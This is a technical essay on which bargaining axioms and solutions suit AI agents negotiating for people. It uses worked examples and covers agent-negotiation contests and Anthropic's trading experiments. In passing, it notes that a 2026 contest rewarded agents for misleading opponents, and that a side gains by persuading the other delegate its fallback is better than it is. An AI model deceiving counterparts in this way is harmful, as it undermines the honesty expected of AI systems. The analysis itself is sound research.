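# Which bargaining axioms matter when AI agents negotiate for people

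## The bargaining problem, its axioms and its solutions

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies situations in which two or more parties can all gain from an agreement, but prefer different agreements and can each refuse. A union and an employer negotiating a wage are in this position, as are two states negotiating a trade treaty. The field in its present form goes back to the mathematician John Nash, who in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) represented a negotiation as a set of numbers, listed a few conditions that the outcome should meet, and proved that exactly one rule meets them. Economists call the conditions axioms and the rule a bargaining solution. Later writers dropped some of these axioms, added others and arrived at different rules, so the theory now contains several precise but incompatible answers to what a reasonable deal is.

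The choice among these rules becomes a design question when an AI agent, the delegate, negotiates for a person, the principal. The delegate works from its own picture of which deals are possible, how much each side values them, and what happens if the talks fail. Nash assumed that bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, can compare their own desires accurately, and know each other's preferences in full. A delegate, however, may have missed some of the options, or may have based its estimate of the other side's position on what that side told it. Several of the axioms describe what should happen to the deal when the options or the numbers change, so one can read them as claims about which mistakes in the picture matter.

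### From a negotiation to a set of numbers

The numbers are utilities. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for more desirable outcomes, and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. If someone finds getting B for sure as good as a coin toss between A and C, the utility of B lies halfway between those of A and C. Preferences over gambles thus carry information about how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, but they do not fix a zero or a unit. If u describes a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

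Nash illustrated how goods become numbers with a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each man assigns a utility to each object (the pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack), and the utility of a bundle is the sum of the utilities of its objects. If Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, he gives up objects worth 8 to him and gets objects worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and gets 9, a gain of 5. The pair (12, 5) represents this swap. Every other possible swap also has a pair, so the negotiation can be drawn as a set of points on a graph.

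The option set, S, contains all the pairs of payoffs (x₁, x₂) that the two sides could reach. The fallback, d = (d₁, d₂), is the pair they get without a deal. A deal in S needs the agreement of both sides, whereas either side can bring about d alone by walking away (Kıbrıs, 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). The theory usually assumes that S is bounded, includes its own edge, and contains at least one deal that both sides prefer to the fallback. It also assumes that S is convex, which means that the straight line between any two deals lies in S as well. The sides can reach the points on that line by lottery. For example, a couple that cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, and each partner's utility from the toss is the average of their utilities from the two outings. Finally, the theory assumes that the sides can throw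 payoff away, which means that if a deal is available, so is any worse one that still leaves both at or above the fallback.

A deal is efficient if no other deal in S makes one side better off without making the other worse off. The ideal point, a = (a₁, a₂), pairs the best payoff each side could get in any deal that leaves the other no worse off than its fallback. It usually lies outside S, since both sides can rarely have their best at once. It counts only deals that both sides would accept, following the principle in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that an outcome voluntary behaviour cannot reach should not influence the bargain.

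Two negotiations with the same S and d count as the same problem, and all the rules below give them the same payoffs, even if one concerns tariffs and the other a divorce. Economists call this feature welfarism, and critics have objected to it. It is convenient for analyzing delegates, because any mistake that affects the deal must appear as a mistake in S or d.

One example illustrates all the rules. A supplier and a buyer negotiate a contract, with x₁ the supplier's utility and x₂ the buyer's. No contract is worth more than 80 to the supplier, so x₁ ≤ 80, and the two utilities must together satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 120. Without a contract, both get zero. The efficient deals lie on the straight line from (0, 60) to (80, 20), along which each extra unit of utility for the buyer reduces the supplier's utility by two. The ideal point, which gives each party its maximum, is (80, 60). It is infeasible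 because 80 + 2 × 60 = 200, which exceeds 120.

### The axioms

F(S, d) is the deal that a rule F gives for the option set S and the fallback d, and F₁ and F₂ are its two payoffs. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, a survey by Thomson (2022), distinguishes "punctual" axioms, which apply to one problem at a time, from "relational" axioms, which connect the deals in two related problems. Efficiency, individual rationality and symmetry are punctual.

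Efficiency requires that S contain no deal y, other than x = F(S, d) itself, with y₁ ≥ x₁ and y₂ ≥ x₂. The weaker version that Nash wrote down in 1950 rules out x only if both sides could do strictly better, with y₁ > x₁ and y₂ > x₂ for some y in S. Individual rationality requires F₁(S, d) ≥ d₁ and F₂(S, d) ≥ d₂, since a side that would do worse than its fallback would walk away. Symmetry requires F₁(S, d) = F₂(S, d) whenever the two sides' positions are interchangeable, meaning that d₁ = d₂ and that S contains (v, u) whenever it contains (u, v). Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill, which makes it an assumption about the people bargaining as well as about S and d.

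The relational axioms matter more when a delegate misunderstands the problem, because the true problem and the delegate's version of it are two related problems. One of these axioms, scale invariance, covers changes to the zero and unit of each party's payoffs. If we replace each payoff xᵢ, in both S and d, with kᵢxᵢ + cᵢ, for any positive kᵢ and any cᵢ, then the payoffs in the deal must change from Fᵢ to kᵢFᵢ + cᵢ, so the underlying contract stays the same.

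Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), removing options that were not chosen does not change the solution. Formally, if T is a subset of S, the fallback d is the same, and F(S, d) lies in T, then F(T, d) = F(S, d). Nash's paper does not name this axiom. Thomson prefers the neutral term "contraction independence" because critics dispute whether the removed options were irrelevant.

Monotonicity axioms cover the addition of options. Suppose T contains S and the fallback d is the same. Strong monotonicity requires that neither side lose by the change, so F₁(T, d) ≥ F₁(S, d) and F₂(T, d) ≥ F₂(S, d). Individual monotonicity requires Fᵢ(T, d) ≥ Fᵢ(S, d) only when the best payoff of the other side, j, is unchanged, meaning aⱼ(T, d) = aⱼ(S, d). In that case, for any payoff side j might demand, the most side i can get is at least as high in T as in S.

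### Four rules and four contracts

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the fallback, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂). In the example, efficiency puts the deal on the line x₂ = (120 − x₁)/2, so the product is x₁(120 − x₁)/2. It peaks at x₁ = 60, halfway between its zeros at 0 and 120, and the contract is (60, 30). There, a small move along the line that raises one side's gain by one per cent lowers the other's by about one per cent. Percentages don't depend on units, so a change of unit leaves the Nash solution at the same contract.

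Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, arrived at a different rule from a different list of four axioms. Their solution is the efficient deal at which

(x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂),

so that each side gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. On a graph, one draws a straight line from the fallback to the ideal point and stops at the edge of the option set. Here the line consists of the points (80t, 60t). The budget gives 80t + 120t = 120, hence t = 0.6, and the contract is (48, 36).

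The egalitarian solution goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). It equalises the gains themselves, x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂, and makes them as large as the option set allows. If both payoffs equal x, the budget gives 3x = 120, so the contract is (40, 40). Kalai's wider family of proportional solutions also allows other fixed ratios between the gains.

The relative utilitarian solution rescales each side's utility to run from zero to one, then chooses the deal with the largest total. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) defines it this way. The solution maximises (x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) + (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂), which in the example is x₁/80 + x₂/60. Along the efficient line, the supplier gains two units for every unit the buyer gives up, which adds 2/80 = 0.025 to the total and subtracts 1/60, or about 0.017. Every such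 exchange raises the total, so the solution is the end of the line, (80, 20).

| Solution | Deal (supplier, buyer) | Supplier's share of its best payoff | Buyer's share of its best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (60, 30) | 75% | 50% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (48, 36) | 60% | 60% |
| Egalitarian | (40, 40) | 50% | 67% |
| Relative utilitarian | (80, 20) | 100% | 33% |

All four contracts are efficient and both sides prefer each of them to no deal, yet the supplier gets twice as much under the relative utilitarian contract as under the egalitarian one. The supplier has an advantage in this problem because its best payoff of 80 still leaves the buyer 20, whereas the buyer's best payoff of 60 leaves the supplier nothing. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes the Nash solution as more responsive to this sort of advantage than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the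 other of the two best-known rules. Consistent with this, the supplier gets 60 under the Nash solution and 48 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

The rules also differ in the axioms they satisfy. The table holds for two-sided problems with the properties listed earlier.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | yes | weaker version only | yes |
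| Individual rationality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes, for the set of tied deals |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no | yes |
| IIA | yes | no | yes | no |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | yes | no |
| Strong monotonicity | no | no | yes | no |

The supplier-buyer example provides most of the counterexamples. If we remove every contract that gives the buyer more than 40, the contracts that the four solutions originally selected all remain available, so under IIA none of them should change. The Nash and egalitarian contracts stay the same. The Kalai-Smorodinsky contract moves from (48, 36) to (60, 30) because the ideal point falls from (80, 60) to (80, 40). The relative utilitarian solution now maximises x₁/80 + x₂/40, so every efficient contract from (40, 40) to (80, 20) ties for first place. Restoring the removed contracts enlarges the option set but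 lowers the supplier's Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff from 60 to 48, which violates strong monotonicity.

To test individual monotonicity, we return to the original problem and relax the budget to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100, with payoffs capped at 80 for the supplier and 60 for the buyer. All the old contracts remain available, many new ones are added, and the ideal point stays at (80, 60). The Nash contract becomes (50, 50), which gives the supplier 10 less than before. The relative utilitarian contract becomes (40, 60), which gives the supplier 40 less. Both sides gain under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, at roughly (57, 43), and under the egalitarian solution, at (50, 50).

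The egalitarian solution has its own weaknesses, including that it depends on the scale used for each side's payoffs. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff t between 0 and 1, with payoffs of 1 − t for the Union and t for the candidate. Every symmetric rule he applies sets the tariff at 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoff numbers doesn't change its preferences, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky tariffs stay at 1/2, but the egalitarian tariff rises to 2/3, where 2(1 − t) = t. The solution can also miss an outcome that would help one side without hurting the other. If the supplier could get up to 80 and the buyer up to 30, with no conflict between the two, the egalitarian contract would be (30, 30), although (80, 30) would leave the buyer no worse off.

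### What a characterisation theorem proves

A characterisation theorem shows that exactly one rule satisfies every axiom on a list. Nash's theorem does this for efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and IIA. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced IIA with individual monotonicity and kept the other three axioms. For the egalitarian solution, Kıbrıs derives a theorem from Kalai's work that uses symmetry, strong monotonicity, the weaker version of efficiency, and invariance to changes in the zero of a utility scale but not in its unit.

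The example shows why Nash's axioms force (60, 30). Scale invariance lets us divide the supplier's payoffs by 60 and the buyer's by 30, so the Nash contract becomes (1, 1), the budget becomes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and the supplier's limit becomes x₁ ≤ 4/3. Without the supplier's limit, the feasible set is a symmetric triangle, in which symmetry and efficiency allow only (1, 1). Restoring the limit removes some contracts but not (1, 1), so by IIA (1, 1) remains the solution. Undoing the division gives (60, 30).

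The argument for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts with a smaller set of contracts and extends the result to the full option set. Dividing the payoffs by 80 and 60 moves the ideal point to (1, 1) and the contract to (0.6, 0.6). The smaller set contains only the mixtures of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). It is symmetric, so its deal must be (0.6, 0.6). The full option set contains this set and has the same ideal point, so by individual monotonicity neither side may get less than 0.6 in the full set. Since (0.6, 0.6) is efficient there, neither side can get more without pushing the other below 0.6. The argument for the egalitarian solution starts instead with the square with corners at (0, 0) and (40, 40). Strong monotonicity then guarantees each side at least 40 in the full set, and since (40, 40) is efficient there, neither can get more.

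No bargaining rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, IIA and individual monotonicity together. Nash proved that only the Nash solution satisfies the first four, and Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that only their solution satisfies the first three and individual monotonicity. The example shows that these are different rules. A designer may want a delegate's deals not to depend on arbitrary units, not to change when unchosen options are removed, and not to leave a party worse off when its options improve. The designer has to give up one of these protections, or else efficiency or symmetry.

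*Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (Baris, 2018) obtains the relative utilitarian solution by keeping Nash's other axioms and replacing IIA with "weak linearity". This axiom applies to bargainers who do not yet know which option set they will face. If they plan a deal for each possible set, the average of the planned deals should be the solution to the average of the sets.

A theorem of this kind does not show that anyone ought to accept the axioms. Kıbrıs distinguishes two uses of a bargaining rule, predicting what rational negotiators will agree on and recommending an outcome as an arbitrator might, and notes that an axiom suited to one use may not suit the other. Without symmetry, the rest of Nash's axioms allow a whole family of weighted Nash solutions, which maximise (x₁ − d₁)ᵖ(x₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ, where p is the first side's bargaining power. In the supplier's case the result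 is (120p, 60(1 − p)) for p up to 2/3. A weight of 1/2 gives the usual Nash contract, 2/5 gives (48, 36), 1/3 gives (40, 40), and 2/3 gives (80, 20). Each of the four contracts is therefore a weighted Nash solution for some p, so a principal who sees only one signed contract cannot tell which rule the delegate followed.

A deeper disagreement concerns what the utilities represent. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) identifies two conceptions in bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers with no meaning beyond one person's preferences, whereas the egalitarian solution treats them as amounts of something concrete, such as willingness to pay, that can be compared across people. Scale invariance may or may not be a virtue, depending on which conception fits the case. If both sides' payoffs are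 in euros, and a euro matters equally to both, ignoring the unit discards information.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat groups of people who must share one predictive model as bargainers, with the accuracy of a simple baseline model as the fallback. They predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age, where the non-white group had about ten times as much accuracy to gain. A method that compares the groups' shortfalls in absolute units gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement, but put white workers below the baseline by 74% of their possible improvement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave each group 57% of its possible improvement. This is a good case against comparing shortfalls in absolute units when the groups' possible gains differ this much, but it does not by itself support equal fractions over alternatives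 such as the Nash product.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, raises a different objection to both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible object to one of two people. Both solutions recommend a fair coin toss and rank it strictly above giving the object to either person outright. An arbitrator who maximises expected utility cannot rank the toss that way, because its value is the average of the values of the two awards and so cannot exceed both. The relative utilitarian solution ranks the toss and the two awards equally, and Peitler derives it from axioms that require this kind of consistency and are incompatible with IIA in its full form. Many people will feel that the toss is fairer. Peitler replies that much of its appeal comes from the public procedure, which people value for its own sake, or from the protection it gives against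 a biased arbitrator, whereas the theory assumes an unbiased one. That assumption is reasonable in a theory of ideal arbitration, but much harder to accept for a principal who cannot inspect the other side's delegate.

Nash's axioms can fail to determine a single deal even when both parties accept all of them. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, shows that the axioms lead to different results depending on whether the parties think in terms of gains over no deal or sacrifices from the ideal point. He therefore restricts IIA to option sets in which every deal is at least as good as the fallback for both sides and none exceeds either side's ideal payoff. When payoffs are scaled so that the fallback is at (0, 0) and the largest gains are at (1, 1), any solution that gives the same answer from both perspectives must lie between the utilitarian deal and the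 deal with equal gains. For the supplier and the buyer, that range runs from (80, 20) to (48, 36), so the supplier's payoff can still vary by 32 units.

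## How an AI delegate forms its picture of a negotiation, and how the picture goes wrong

All four rules take the option set S and the fallback d as given, but a delegate has to work both out. It must learn what its principal wants, list the possible deals, estimate what each deal is worth to the other side and what each side gets if the talks fail, and then make and answer offers based on those estimates. Automated negotiation, a branch of computer science that builds software negotiators, has methods for each step. Many predate language models, but a delegate built on a language model faces the same tasks, often with only a short conversation to learn from.

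### Learning what the principal wants

Most negotiations concern several issues at once. For a job offer these might be the salary, the number of office days and the start date, each with a handful of possible values. The standard model gives every value of every issue a score between 0 and 1, gives each issue a weight, and takes the utility of a deal to be the weighted sum

U = w₁e₁(v₁) + w₂e₂(v₂) + … + wₙeₙ(vₙ),

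where vᵢ is the value agreed for issue i, eᵢ(vᵢ) is its score and wᵢ is the weight of the issue. Such a utility is additive. Ten issues with five values each allow 5¹⁰ deals, almost ten million, but an additive utility over them needs only 50 scores and ten weights. In exchange for this economy, the model assumes that the worth of one issue never depends on another. It cannot represent a job-seeker to whom a company car is worth a great deal with five office days and nothing with none.

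Few people could fill in even the 60 numbers. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) explains that people usually cannot define their preferences before seeing some tentative results, that a complete specification takes more time and effort than they can spare, and that qualitative preferences are hard to quantify. The delegate therefore has to ask questions. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) distinguishes value queries, which ask for the utility of a particular contract, from comparison queries, which ask only whether one contract is better than another and are easier to answer.

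Each answer rules out some weights. If the job-seeker prefers an extra €200 a month to an extra day at home, the delegate can discard every set of weights that ranks them the other way and choose its next question to split what remains. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) chooses questions adaptively in this way, assuming that the person never answers wrongly. Even then, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) shows that estimating a linear utility over d attributes to within ε takes at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) comparisons. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidate weights, and every extra attribute multiplies that number, so twice as many attributes require roughly twice as many questions. Real answers are also noisy when two options are nearly equal.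 The same paper models this by allowing each answer to be off by up to a margin δ, which makes answers about deals closer together than δ unreliable.

In another method, the user supplies a partial ranking of sample deals. The agent in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) searches for the weights and scores that best reproduce that ranking.

A few answers leave many weightings possible, but the delegate still has to act. One popular criterion is minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Suppose the job-seeker's answers don't show whether she cares mainly about salary or leave, and the employer might agree to any of three contracts.

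| Contract | Utility if salary matters most | Utility if leave matters most | Largest shortfall from the best contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| High salary | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Long leave | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The delegate aims for the mixed contract. Suppose the employer now withdraws the long-leave contract, which the delegate was not going to choose. The high-salary contract then falls short of the best remaining contract by at most 2 and the mixed one by at most 4, so the delegate switches to high salary. Minimax regret thus violates the one-person counterpart of IIA. A delegate that uses it can change its choice when an option it did not want is withdrawn, even if it then applies the Nash solution, which satisfies IIA.

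### The possible deals, the other side and the two fallbacks

In the International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly tournament for software negotiators, the organisers supply the list of deals. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes a contest problem as a set of issues, each with discrete possible values, and a private, fixed utility function for each agent. Outside a contest, a contract can be missing from the delegate's list because nobody mentioned the issue it depends on. It can also be missing because the full list is too long to search. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that in the main league of the 2025 contest, one agent negotiated with several opponents in turn and earned its score from the combination of deals. The number of combinations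 grew exponentially, many entrants had memory problems, and some let their agents work from a sample of the outcomes.

The delegate also needs the other side's utilities, since all four rules use both payoffs. The simplest opponent models count how often each value appears in the other side's offers. A buyer who asks for first-week delivery in nine offers out of ten, while varying the payment terms, probably cares about fast delivery. *Learnable Strategies* uses a model of this kind, which gives high scores to values that recur and estimates the weight of each issue by comparing successive batches of offers.

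*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) uses Bayesian learning instead. The agent generates a fixed number of hypotheses about the opponent's utility, each an additive function with a triangular curve for every issue, and updates their probabilities as offers arrive. Its estimate is the probability-weighted sum of the hypotheses. The method assumes that the opponent concedes at a roughly constant rate, so an offer lowers the probability of any hypothesis under which the opponent would have conceded too much too soon. This assumption fails when the opponent holds firm until the deadline.

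Neither method can measure both sides' satisfaction in a common unit, because offers contain no information about how the other side's satisfaction compares with the principal's. The modeller has to fix a scale by convention. Both methods also give the other side a reason to choose offers that influence the model. The 2026 challenge of ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* rewarded agents for misleading their opponents as well as for the deals they made.

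Fallbacks are harder to observe than preferences, because a side reveals its fallback for certain only by walking away. A principal can tell the delegate the lowest price she would accept, but the delegate has to estimate the other side's limit. *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) cites work by Zeng and Sycara (1998) in which a buyer uses Bayes' rule to learn the seller's reservation price, the lowest price the seller would take. Suppose a buyer thinks that limits of €60 and €80 are equally likely, and that a seller with the higher limit is three times as likely to open at €100. If the seller opens at €100, the probability of the €80 limit rises to 3/4 and the expected limit from €70 to €75. This result depends on the assumed ratio of three to one, and a seller who knows the buyer assumes it can open at €100 whatever its limit.

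A negotiator's fallback may consist of other negotiations. In one scenario of the 2025 contest, a job hunter bargains with several employers and keeps the best of the resulting deals. An offer in hand is the fallback for the next negotiation, and the prospect of later offers raises that fallback further. Some agents ignored future deals, so they underestimated their fallback. Aydoğan and colleagues consider this a limit on performance, yet one of these agents tied for first place, with a score of 0.399, with an agent that estimated the likelihood of further deals.

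### Making and accepting offers

ANAC's leagues generally use the alternating offers protocol. One side makes an opening offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. A typical agent starts near its own best deal and gradually lowers the minimum utility it will ask for or accept. One of the two joint winners in 2025 used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to set how fast it conceded.

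A bargaining solution can serve as a target for the delegate or as a standard for judging its deals. A designer can have the delegate compute the Nash solution from its picture of the negotiation and refuse anything much worse. The 2025 league scored agents partly on how far their deals were from the Nash solution. The axioms describe how the target changes when the picture changes, but they don't govern the haggling, so the final deal may differ from the target.

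A more detailed model of the opponent does not always lead to better results. The same contest included a supply-chain league, in which agents ran factories and negotiated with many suppliers and customers at once. For the second year in a row, the winners of both tracks relied on rules of thumb for that market rather than on complex opponent models. In the more complex track, the winning agent based its price floors on expected manufacturing and storage costs. Estimating its own fallback well seems to have helped it more than estimating everyone else's preferences in detail would have. But this market was volatile and offered many alternative partners, and a one-off negotiation between two sides may reward different skills.

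In most of these contests, each agent receives its own side's exact utility function. The 2019 league was an exception; its agents had to elicit a user's preferences while negotiating, according to the history page *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)*. Contest results are therefore weak evidence about the first step, turning a person's wishes into numbers. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, tested that step with real people in two experiments.

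### Two markets in which Claude traded for people

In the first, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025 Claude interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions, and each had a budget of $100. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack in ordinary language, without consulting the participants again. They struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the participants met afterwards to exchange the goods. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals at around 4, the balanced midpoint of a seven-point scale, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

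Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, and the median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Average fairness ratings were 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

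Instructions about style made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. The figures principals supplied seem to have mattered more than the tone they requested, but participants chose their own instructions, so the comparison was not controlled.

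Project Deal had no independent record of what people wanted, so it cannot show how often agents misread their principals. In one known error, an agent bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic remarks that the agent had modeled his taste uncannily well. In bargaining terms, the agent got his fallback wrong, since he would still have had a snowboard without a deal.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, describes an experiment in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to a trading floor to swap the book for another. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, puts the number of participants at 201. The employees also ranked ten books themselves. According to Anthropic, these rankings were used to score how well each agent represented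 its person, but 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says employees gave their agents a ranked list to trade with.

After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs on average. That is about 27 of the 45 pairs, whereas random guesses would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but it is an unreliable basis for trading. If the errors were spread evenly over the pairs, about two in five swaps that the agent ranked as improvements would leave the person with a book they liked less. The harm may be smaller, since errors are probably more common between books that the person likes about equally.

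This helps explain why Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall more to what the agents didn't know about their participants than to how they traded. Better haggling gets an agent more of what it believes its participant wants, but doesn't correct that belief if it is wrong. Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model made more difference than the instructions. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and half to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that upgrading from Haiku to Opus brought a gain six times as large. The gain from upgrading may not come from trading skill alone, because a stronger model may also infer more from the same chat.

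AI delegates can miss possible gains even when they know what their principals want. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with the option of using AI assistance. The experimenters assigned each player a private value for every colour, so delegates did not have to find out their principals' preferences. In simulations, groups made up only of AI agents achieved 59.5% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 53.7% for human groups without AI. That maximum assumes that everyone's values are public, but players knew only their own, and the game ended after nine turns. Human groups with access to an AI delegate scored 8.4 percentage points above the human baseline, although the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). Anthropic's diagnosis of missing knowledge about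 the principal therefore fits a swap that follows a five-minute chat, but it may fit less well where the delegate knows its principal thoroughly and its counterpart hardly at all.

Anthropic is looking for ways to narrow the gap between agent and principal. Colliander, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company has explored a signed document confirming the agent's task and rules, and is considering how often an agent should check back during a negotiation. The Project Swap researchers also suggest that agents may need to pass a test showing that they have understood their client.

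### Three kinds of robustness and five errors

Such checks can reduce the errors in a delegate's picture but will not remove them. Let (S, d) be the true problem and (Ŝ, d̂) the delegate's version of it. A rule can be robust to an error in three senses. In the first, the rule selects the same contract from both versions. In the second, the contract may change, but neither side's payoff changes by more than K·ε, where ε is the size of the error and K is a known constant. In the third, the error moves the deal only in a known direction, so the principal knows which side it favours but not how much it changes the payoffs.

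The supplier and the buyer can illustrate all three. Suppose no contract is worth more than 41 to the buyer, and a delegate overlooks all those worth more than 39.

| Solution | Deal from the true option set | Deal from the delegate's option set |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (60, 30) | (60, 30) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (59.3, 30.4) | (60.8, 29.6) |
| Relative utilitarian | (80, 20) | (42, 39) |

The Nash deal does not change when the delegate overlooks the buyer's best contracts. The Kalai-Smorodinsky deal changes the supplier's payoff by less than 0.8 units for each unit of error, and individual monotonicity guarantees that the oversight cannot help the buyer. The relative utilitarian deal has neither this bound nor this guarantee. An error of two units lowers the supplier's payoff by 38 units and raises the buyer's by 19.

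In this example, the delegate's option set has deals missing or added. If the rule satisfies IIA, this error does not change the outcome unless the right contract is missing or the rule chooses an imagined one. The monotonicity axioms cover some of those exceptions, but they guarantee only the direction in which the outcome shifts. Misjudged preferences, as in Project Swap, cause the same kind of error. Utilities determine where each deal lies on the graph, so a delegate that undervalues a deal in effect deletes a true point and adds a false one. A delegate with the wrong issue weights does this to nearly every deal. IIA then helps little, because the misplaced points will usually include the one the rule should have chosen.

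A delegate may also get the units wrong, for instance by treating one point of the other side's utility as equal to one point of its principal's. This error doesn't affect solutions that satisfy scale invariance, so of the four deals only the egalitarian one would change.

Mistakes about the curvature of a person's utility function are more serious. Suppose two people are dividing €100, and neither gets anything if they disagree. If each person's utility equals the money they receive, the Nash solution gives each €50. If one of them is risk-averse, so that €x has a utility of √x to her, the Nash solution gives her only €33.33. Neither scale invariance nor any other axiom in the earlier list covers a change of curvature. To detect the difference, the delegate would have to ask her about gambles, because both utility functions rank sums of money the same way. In this example the mistake works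 in her favour, because a delegate that wrongly treats her utility as equal to the money will aim for €50.

A delegate may also be wrong about a fallback. If the buyer in the original example would get 10 rather than zero without a contract, the Nash deal moves from (60, 30) to (50, 35). IIA and the two monotonicity axioms don't apply here because they hold the fallback fixed. Another axiom, disagreement-point monotonicity, requires that a side not end up worse off when its fallback improves and everything else stays the same. A side may therefore gain, and cannot lose, by persuading the other delegate that its own fallback is better than it is.

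Finally, the delegate may split issues that belong together, or bundle issues that the parties could settle separately. Suppose two sides must divide two goods. The first good is worth 10 to side 1 and 2 to side 2, and the second is worth 2 to side 1 and 10 to side 2. If they apply the Nash solution to each good separately, they halve both and get 6 each. If they negotiate over both goods together, each side takes the good it values more and gets 10. Kalai's work on proportional solutions contains an axiom for a related case, in which the parties first settle part of the problem and then use that deal as the fallback for talks about the whole. The egalitarian solution satisfies this axiom, and in this example it gives each side 10 whether they negotiate in these two stages or all at once. The axiom applies only if the second round can reopen the first deal. If the deal on each good is final,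 the egalitarian solution gives each side 1⅔ per good, or 3⅓ in total, compared with 6 from separate Nash deals.

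## Independence of irrelevant alternatives: options that nobody would choose

A delegate's list of possible deals is likely to be least reliable at its extremes. Negotiators mostly discuss deals near a plausible compromise, so they tend to find mistakes there. They rarely propose that one side take almost everything, so they seldom check whether it could. The other side can therefore distort the list with little risk of being caught. It might remove deals by claiming that its head office never approves more than half, or add deals that it would never sign.

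Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) limits how changes to the list of options can affect the deal. It is defined in terms of removing options, but it also applies when options are added. A rule that satisfies IIA must then either keep the old deal or choose one of the new options. It cannot switch to a different option from the old list.

### A false limit on one side's best payoff

Suppose two sides divide 100 units of payoff, and both get nothing if they disagree. Any split with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100 is possible, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select (50, 50). Now suppose side 2 can get at most 50, perhaps because of a regulation. This cap removes every split that gives side 2 more than 50, none of which either solution had selected. The Nash solution stays at (50, 50), but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (66.7, 33.3). It gives each side the same fraction of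 its best possible payoff, and the cap lowers the ideal point from (100, 100) to (100, 50), so side 1 now gets twice as much as side 2.

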